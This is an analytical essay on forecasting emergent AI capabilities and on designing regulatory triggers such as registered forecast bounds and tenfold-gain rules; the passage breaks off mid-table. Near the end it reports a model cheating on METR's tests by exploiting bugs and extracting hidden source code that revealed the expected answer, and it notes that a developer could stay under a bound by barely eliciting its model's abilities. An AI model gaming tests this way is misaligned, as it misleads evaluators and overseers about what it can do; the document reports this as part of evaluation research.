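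Specialists misjudged what a language model would need to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is being used. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers doubted whether more scale would ever be enough. They suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design but used about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance. The proposed redesign might also have worked, but it was not necessary.

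The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² training operations, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³. In another case, training models to follow instructions made small ones worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, but a different group later got the same behaviour from smaller models with another architecture. A threshold found in one company's models may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold in another's.

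Wei and colleagues conclude that no one can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This is a much narrower claim than saying that no one can predict them at all. If every small model scores zero, a line through the scores will stay at zero, but a forecaster may have something better to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues looked for such a measure on six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance. However, they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise.

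Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the score counts only perfect answers, then

chance of success = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | All ten right | All fifty right |
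|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

On the ten-step task, a researcher who gives credit for each correct step sees a modest improvement from 8.0 to 9.9, while one who counts only perfect answers sees success rise from 11% to 90%. By the second measure, the model seems to have no ability on the fifty-step task until its accuracy per step is well above 90%. Small tests make the effect worse. A model that succeeds 0.3% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about three times out of four, so the test will often miss its early progress. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

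People usually need the whole task done. Someone who asks for the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with most of the digits right. Bubeck says the same of mathematics, where a single mistake invalidates a proof. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric is partly a question about what counts as mastering a task. An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a network does not get in by completing nine. When the success rate on the whole task goes from 11% to 90%, what people can do with the model really changes, regardless of how accuracy per step changed.

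Attackers who can retry many times would see the jump even earlier. At 60% accuracy per step, twenty independent attempts at a ten-step task give about an 11% chance of at least one success. At 80%, they give about a 90% chance, although a single attempt still succeeds only 11% of the time. Most of the increase therefore happens while a single-attempt test still gives low scores. If the first failure alerts the defender, the single-attempt figures apply instead. The scoring rule should match how people will use the model, which a developer may not know.

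A model's success on a multi-step task can jump even if its accuracy on each step rises smoothly, but this does much less to show that the jump is unpredictable. If the number of steps is known, a forecaster can estimate when the jump will come by extrapolating from past accuracy per step. For an even chance of completing ten steps, for example, the model needs about 93% accuracy on each. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, then a restriction triggered by sudden gains might be justified for a model whose jump good forecasters predicted, while a restriction triggered by surprise would not apply to that model.

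The calculation requires someone to have thought of the task and measured its steps. It also assumes that the model cannot correct a mistake. Bubeck thinks anything able to produce long proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors, and a model that learned to do this could improve faster than the calculation predicts.

There is also evidence that the scoring rule cannot explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection and pointed out that abilities also emerge on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to produce a long chain of correct steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, by replacing accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer and with the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in its probabilities.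 Both measures are continuous, yet performance on them still began to improve only after loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found sudden changes on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe text produced by small models, so the finding is only weak evidence about how dangerous skills develop in frontier models.

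*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Many of the sharp curves on multi-step tasks are probably due to the scoring rule. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing steadily. This matters for a restriction mainly if the finer measure existed beforehand and somebody was tracking it.

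### OpenAI's perplexity record

Loss is the obvious candidate for such a measure. The 2024 paper on the loss perspective proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published what amounts to a record of emergence in this sense to support a proposal for common limits on development.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that appeared |
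|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | An upgraded model | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected | Unknown |

The mathematics case is the most detailed. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

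Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, concedes that these levels were not clear beforehand. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Both statements are about where on the scale an ability appears. Many people had predicted that AI would eventually become good at mathematics, but they had no way to translate a loss of 0.76 into a list of skills. OpenAI knows even less about the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where it can't name the skills either, so there is much less to test for.

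Abilities may seem to appear more suddenly than they did, because people notice an ability only when someone asks a model to use it. In the spring of 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, reports that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the result. The essay argues that to demonstrate a step up in ability, a company has to show that its earlier models could not do the same thing.

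Another surprise came in August, when OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten major problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two existing models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He concludes that there had been an overhang of undiscovered proofs that models could already find. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, since picking a problem that an AI has already solved is itself a hint. Still, the surprise in such cases may come partly from people not having asked existing models to try the problems.

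This explanation works less well for the results at 0.76, because OpenAI had been asking for over a year. But the number of results also depends on how much a company asks. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October from a single internal model after trying it on about 4,000 problems. Comparing these with the ten results in August doesn't show how much stronger the newer model is unless the two efforts were similar. A result can also astonish mathematicians and still fit a trend. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* treated the geometry proof as the next step in a fairly steady progression from school arithmetic to research.

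Post-training is a more serious complication because, as Pachocki acknowledges, loss doesn't measure it. The models below 0.8 benefited from years of improvements in reasoning that came after GPT-4. Their skill in mathematics may require both low loss and the newer training, so the record doesn't show that low loss alone produced it, or that an otherwise similar model at 0.81 would have lacked it.

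The numbers may be inaccurate. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so if the new scheme split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made after GPT-4. OpenAI also admits that the held-out code set is small, which makes differences in the second decimal place less certain. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

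Even accurate numbers would be hard to extrapolate. Part of any text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. In that case, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 could matter more than the slightly larger one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and its effects would be hard to predict from past steps.

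Forecasters could test the record by checking whether other companies' models gain the same abilities at the same loss. Microsoft has made a start by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief cautions that companies' scores are not directly comparable. If other companies' models did gain the same abilities at the same loss, forecasters could use the leading company's record to predict what those models will do, but they would still have no such record for the leading model.

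## How predictability is judged before a model is trained or released

The developer of the leading model can extrapolate from its own smaller models, look for early signs inside a model during training, or ask people for forecasts. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on abilities far simpler than the ones regulators worry about.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

To predict a large model's loss, a developer trains several small models, fits a scaling law to their results and extrapolates. Similar methods work for some skills once models have begun to acquire them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that OpenAI has made such predictions for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the models it extrapolated from.

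Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question. It chooses correctly if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong answer, but incorrectly if the whole 0.6 falls on one of them. A forecaster who correctly predicts the 0.4 therefore still doesn't know whether the model will get the question right.

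The researchers tested five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated how closely the result followed training computation from one model to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The correlation weakened further when they marked each answer as just right or wrong.

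These errors don't cancel out over a long test. If a model moves probability from one wrong answer to another, its score changes only when one of them was close to beating the right answer. The Brier score is continuous but has the same problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they found that these probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude between questions where the right answer is equally probable. For now, a developer can forecast the probability of the right answer fairly well, but the public cares more about how often the model is right.

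None of this helps when every existing model scores at chance. In that case, Snell and colleagues finetune the models, which here means training them further on examples of a single task. A finetuned model acquires an ability at a higher loss, and so earlier in development, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. The more finetuning examples they use, the earlier the ability appears.

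They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in its training. They finetuned these on different amounts of data, noted the loss at which performance began to rise, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and the fit supplies k, α and C. Lowering D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a future model should have the ability without finetuning. The researchers checked the answer against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models that did acquire it.

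A prediction counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and it did on all four tasks. The test was then repeated without the most advanced of the small models to see how early the prediction could have been made.

| Task | How far ahead the method worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
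| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The margin of 0.1 is not especially strict. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only about 0.08 on OpenAI's own measure, although the two scales come from different text and are not really comparable. The range of the predictions is also short. PaLM beat chance on Word in Context, where GPT-3 had failed, but it used about eight times GPT-3's computation, so even the best result here might not have extended far enough to predict PaLM's success.

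The method has been tried on one harder task, a programming benchmark called APPS. All three LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but this remains unchecked because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to test.

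The experiment can't start until someone names the task and collects examples. The models tested also differed only in size and training data, so the predictions may not carry over to a new architecture or to an agent that combines many skills. Still, a few hundred examples were often enough, so the developer whose model could read machine code could probably have run the experiment if anyone had thought of the skill. If finetuning had raised the predecessor's score from 6 to 60, the forecasters would have been unlikely to predict 10 to 20. They would also have learned that anyone able to finetune the predecessor could already get most of the ability, which would weaken the case for restricting only the new model.

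### Early signs during training

A developer might instead look for an ability forming inside the network. The best-understood example is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If "Professor Okafor" appears in a document and "Professor" appears again later, the model predicts "Okafor". Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that this takes at least two components. A previous-token head in an early layer tracks which token came before which, and an induction head in a later layer uses this to find what followed the current token last time. The previous-token head forms first, and the ability then appears abruptly.

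Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a model's previous-token score to forecast when it would acquire a copying ability. He trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting points. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. When a model's score reached 0.10, his rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. The typical warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run.

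A rule based on loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning, so in effect it detected the ability as it arrived. The models were tiny, but if anything similar holds at larger scale, a developer watching only its loss curve might learn about a new ability too late to prepare for it.

Howe then held the rule constant and tested it on new models. On a wider model and a language with less repetition, the ability appeared inside the predicted interval in all 10 runs. On a different artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10 runs, about as expected for a 90% interval. He also trained models in which the ability could not form, for example by removing all repetition from the language, and the rule raised no false alarms.

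Howe then looked for conditions in which the rule fails, and found two. In a language where tracking the previous token is useful in itself, the early sign appeared in all 10 runs where the copying ability was impossible, so every one was a false alarm. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same moment removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the wait between the sign and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a proportion, in which the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the sign appeared. This version passed a further blind test on all 5 runs.

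The paper's largest dataset, 466 training runs, comes from the project's earlier work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples learns the general rule much later. In that work, the forecasting system with the fewest false alarms stopped giving any warning when Howe changed the training method. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but was mostly detecting his own interventions. The project as a whole met four of the conditions for failure that he had set in advance. He deserves credit for reporting this, but he is the sole author and kept the record of his advance predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party.

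Howe's experiment was very different from frontier development. It used one consumer graphics card and studied one ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. Frontier developers also train each large model only once, without comparison runs in which the ability cannot appear, so they can't measure how often their alarm would be false. The results are evidence against the claim that nobody could ever forecast an emergent ability, but they are far from enough for a regulator to determine whether a particular frontier model will surprise its developer.

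### How well people forecast

People can forecast abilities that no formal method covers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including experts in the field and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), to forecast risks from AI and other sources. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the questions by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, especially the superforecasters. Models achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting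 Research Institute, 2025).

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a few hundred experts roughly every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the survey results came out.

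The test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right by luck about one time in twenty, and the question counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts were probably too cautious, but 15 problems are weak evidence that their error was as severe as it looks.

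In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, respondents predicted the time horizon at 80% success, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI agents. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that experts had predicted over eight months came within three weeks, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year remained.

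The same panel seems to doubt that the existing trend will continue. The median expert expects models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The trend may slow, but if it merely continued, the result would surprise these experts even though simple extrapolation predicts it.

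Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
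| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, although the release of OpenAI's o3 raised several of the starting scores while people were still answering. Among the benchmarks, the forecasters were furthest off on cybersecurity. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with little training. Cybersecurity and these weapons are the two subjects that matter most for a restriction, and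 the forecasters did worse on them than on mathematics or machine-learning research, though two questions are too few to establish a pattern.

### A test with registered forecasts

Surveys like these mostly publish medians, and a result above the median is unsurprising because it should happen half the time. A trigger should use an upper bound instead. Suppose the developer listed 20 tests before training its new model and, for each, gave a score it thought the model had only a 5% chance of exceeding. It would deposit these bounds with an outside body, such as a government institute or an auditor. After training, outside testers would run the tests, and the body would compare the scores with the bounds.

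The deposit also has to specify the method of measurement. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a correction to the statistical model lowers recent 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower a result of 3.5 hours to 2.8, which could turn a surprise into an ordinary result without any change in the AI model. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that timing the human workers differently could change the figures by a factor of more than 1.25. The testers would need to decide in advance which version of the test to use, how to score it, and how many attempts and what tools to allow. They should also be able to run the test themselves, because METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or not at all, and a forecast can't trigger anything without a measurement to compare it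 with.

The wording of forecasts can also mislead. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objects that LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone could be certain that 23% of a panel will choose "rapid progress" without thinking that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

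Even with perfectly calibrated forecasters and independent results, the chance that none of the 20 scores exceeds its bound is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A strict rule would therefore raise a false alarm 64% of the time, and a company that released four models a year would have about a 2% chance of a year with no false alarms.

Two obvious fixes are to require at least three surprises out of 20, or to set each bound so high that the model has only a 0.25% chance of exceeding it. How well they work depends on whether test scores rise and fall together, as scores on related skills tend to. The right-hand column assumes normally distributed forecast errors with a correlation of 0.5.

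| Rule | False alarms if results are independent | False alarms if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 scores exceeds its 5% bound | 64% | about 34% |
| At least three exceed their 5% bounds | 8% | about 13% |
| Any exceeds its 0.25% bound | 5% | about 3% |

The very high bounds give the fewest false alarms, but hardly anyone can reliably judge a 0.25% chance. A regulator would need about 150 independent results, or seven or eight models' worth, to tell forecasters who miss 5% of the time from those who miss 10% of the time, and far more to check a 0.25% bound. The method might also change in the meantime, as it did when reasoning models arrived, which would make the old record weaker evidence about the new forecasts.

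Requiring three surprises has a different weakness, because a dangerous new skill may show up on only one test. The model that could read machine code might have scored as forecast on every other test. The rule could therefore also consider the size of a miss. A machine-code score of 21 might justify only rerunning the test, while a score of 71 would justify investigating how the model had learned the skill. Calibration cannot settle whether either score should delay a launch, because that depends on whether a surprising score is evidence of danger.

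Repeated misses in the same direction are more informative than a single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one specialist's reaction to a run of stronger programming models. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 both far exceeded the specialist's expectations, but this alone gave little reason to change them, since some models will inevitably be fairly large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations that had already risen. If each model has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its upper bound, two in a row should do so only once in 400 times. On a larger scale, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes treating abrupt forecasting failures across many fields as a sign that AI has left its normal course of development.

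### Whose forecasts count

LEAP counts a wide range of people as experts. Of the 277 in *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or research staff at policy institutes. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between the professions' forecasts, which weakens the objection that an economist's surprise is a poor reason to hold back a model.

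Disagreement between individuals is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. A score of 50% that year would be higher than many panellists expected and lower than others expected. A regulator could combine all the forecasts into one distribution, which would be wide because the panel disagrees, or give more weight to forecasters with good records. It would need several years of results to identify reliable forecasters, because the most accurate people on AI change from one survey to the next, at least partly by luck.

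A developer's employees know things that outsiders don't. Suppose its engineers had discovered a new training method and privately expected the machine-code score to be between 60 and 80, while outside experts expected 10 to 20. The result, 71, would surprise only the outsiders. The model should pass if the rule is meant to catch developers who don't understand what they are building. But if the rule is meant to give everyone else time to prepare, the engineers' foresight helps little unless they shared it. To tell whether a result surprised the developer or only outsiders, a regulator could collect forecasts from both and keep them sealed until the tests were over.

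This gap may be wide. Murphy and colleagues find that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say is coming. The leaders may have better information, or they may be exaggerating to attract investors and staff. Scoring their forecasts would help show which, because a leader who exaggerated would score badly. Outsiders may also be measuring the wrong system. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a group of forecasters' revised dates for advanced AI. One of its readers suggested that the software METR puts around a model is probably well behind what the companies use internally.

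The company could probably show its plans to only a few outsiders, under confidentiality agreements. The pilot study in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) recruited 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, which is perhaps a realistic size for such a group. A panel of 18 could show whether outsiders with inside information would have been surprised, but it could not represent specialists in general.

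The developer also has a reason to avoid surprises by forecasting badly. If a score above the bound delays the launch, the safest bound on every test is 100%. Researchers who grade forecasts know this problem well. State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review that scores its own past predictions, remarks that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". A scoring rule can penalise bounds that are needlessly high. For a bound with a 5% chance of being too low, the standard penalty is

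0.05 × (bound − score), if the score is at or below the bound

0.95 × (score − bound), if the score is above it

Suppose the model scores 15 on 19 of the developer's tests and 71 on the machine-code test. A forecaster who set every bound at 20 gets a total penalty of 53, nearly all of it from the machine-code test. One who set every bound at 100 gets 82. The honest forecaster, who chose 20, does better despite one large miss. Over many tests, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe.

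A penalty in points won't matter much to a company that stands to lose months of sales, so regulators would need something stronger. They could rely on outside forecasters, whose income depends on accuracy rather than on the launch. They would also have to monitor the testing, since a developer can stay under an honest bound by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities. They could also limit how high a bound may be. A developer that says the machine-code score could be anything up to 100 has admitted that it can't predict the skill, and a rule aimed at unpredictable capabilities could treat that admission as a trigger for restrictions before training begins.

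## Tenfold gains as a criterion

A regulator could compare each new model with an older one, without relying on forecasts, and restrict any that is ten times better. The rule would have to specify how to measure improvement. Between the machine-code reader and its predecessor, successes grew almost twelvefold, from 6 to 71, but failures fell only about threefold, from 94 to 29.

### What has to grow tenfold

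When a score rises from 1% to 10%, successes increase tenfold. A rise from 90% to 99% is also a tenfold gain in one sense, because failures fall from 10% to 1%.

| Measure | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% | 6% to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in successes | 10 times | 1.1 times | 11.8 times |
| Fall in failures | 1.1 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Growth in the odds of success | 11 times | 11 times | 38 times |

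The odds, meaning successes divided by failures, treat the first two rises alike. They also suit ratios better than most measures of AI do, because they have a true zero, and "ten times" makes sense only on a scale that has one. As *General capability* points out, 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. GPT-5 once scored 2.7 on it and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. But odds describe only how a model does on the questions in the test. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in maths and another gets 4, the first has 2.25 times the odds of answering correctly, but few people would call her 2.25 times as good at maths.

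The right measure, like the right scoring rule, depends on how people will use the model. An attacker who can retry freely needs about 100 attempts at a 1% success rate and about 10 at a 10% rate, but going from 90% to 99% saves almost no attempts. For long unattended work, the gain from 90% to 99% matters more than the gain from 1% to 10%. If steps are independent, as in the earlier ten-step example, a model has an even chance of finishing about 7 steps when it gets 90% of them right, and 69 when it gets 99% right. Cutting errors tenfold therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

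A success rate above 10% also cannot rise tenfold, and any rise from zero is an infinite gain. Speed has no such limit, but its value depends on the success rate. Running ten times as fast gives a user ten attempts in the time of one, which raises a 1% chance of success to 9.6% but a 90% chance only to nearly 100%. Effective compute, which some companies use to decide when to test a model again, measures the computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into the model rather than what it can do. A tenfold increase in the harm a user could do is closest to what people worry about, but hardest to measure.

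### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can complete all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

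| Comparison | Scores | Growth in score | Fall in the shortfall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch to Opus 5 | 0.50% to 30.16% | 60 times | 1.4 times |
| Opus 5 to Astra, standard harness | 30.16% to 62.7% | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Astra, standard harness to OpenAI's own features | 62.7% to 99.9% | 1.6 times | 373 times |

A rule triggered by tenfold gains in score would have taken effect at some point on the way to Opus 5 but not for Astra, although Astra gained more percentage points. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The gain from the best score at launch to Opus 5's score was sixtyfold largely because the launch score was so low. If the best score at launch had been 0.25%, the same Opus 5 score would have been a 120-fold gain.

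The last row of the table compares Astra's scores under two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

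The choice of harness can decide whether a gain meets a tenfold threshold. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of almost thirteenfold. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's gain was only eightfold. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. If those features would also triple the 7.8%, the gain with them used for both models was only about fourfold.

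The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter is probably closer to what OpenAI's customers get. A rule could use either, as long as it used the same one for both models. Even then, it might count an ability as new when an older model already had it. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have scored 99.95% with Opus 5. Nobody seems to have verified this, but if it is right, holding Astra back in September would have kept very little from the public.

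### A tenfold rule on a smooth trend

Time horizons have a true zero and no ceiling at 100%, so they suit a ratio better than scores do. But they have been growing exponentially, and anything that grows exponentially will eventually grow tenfold. If the horizon doubles every d days, then

days to grow tenfold = d × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 × d

METR (2026) estimated the doubling time in January from three starting dates.

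| Trend since | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 294 days | 17 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 435 days | 7 times |
| 2019 | 197 days | 653 days | 3.6 times |

Even a doubling time of 207 days would produce a tenfold gain every 688 days. A rule that compared each model with a fixed starting point, and reset that point after every hold, would therefore trigger a hold every ten months to two years even without a sudden jump. That might be a reasonable schedule for inspections, but the rule would not detect anything unusual.

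The rule needs a period as well as a multiple to detect a jump. "Tenfold within a year" would be met constantly at the pace since 2024 and never at either of the slower ones. "Tenfold within six months" would be more selective, since the fastest of the three trends gives only about a fourfold gain in that time. The horizon would have to double every 55 days for a tenfold gain. A regulator could also compare the new model with the value the trend predicts for its date. Ten times that value would put the model 294 days ahead of the 89-day trend, far below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for historical jumps.

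The baseline matters too, because a company can split a large gain across minor versions. Four models in a row, each 1.8 times better than the last, make more than a tenfold gain. It would be safer to compare each new model's horizon with the longest horizon of any model the company had six months earlier, including unreleased ones.

### When the measurement moves more than the model

METR's January update shows why both models in a comparison must attempt the same tasks. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some old ones. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 6.6 times that of this GPT-4 version on the old suite and almost 17 times on the new one. The gain would have met a tenfold threshold only on the new suite, although the models hadn't changed.

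Recent models are harder to measure because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Set against a baseline of 5 hours, that allows anything from almost no gain to a thirteenfold one. (The ratio is probably a bit less uncertain than this, since both models attempted the same tasks and share some of the error.)

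The choice of scoring rule alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured result more than tenfold. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
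|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
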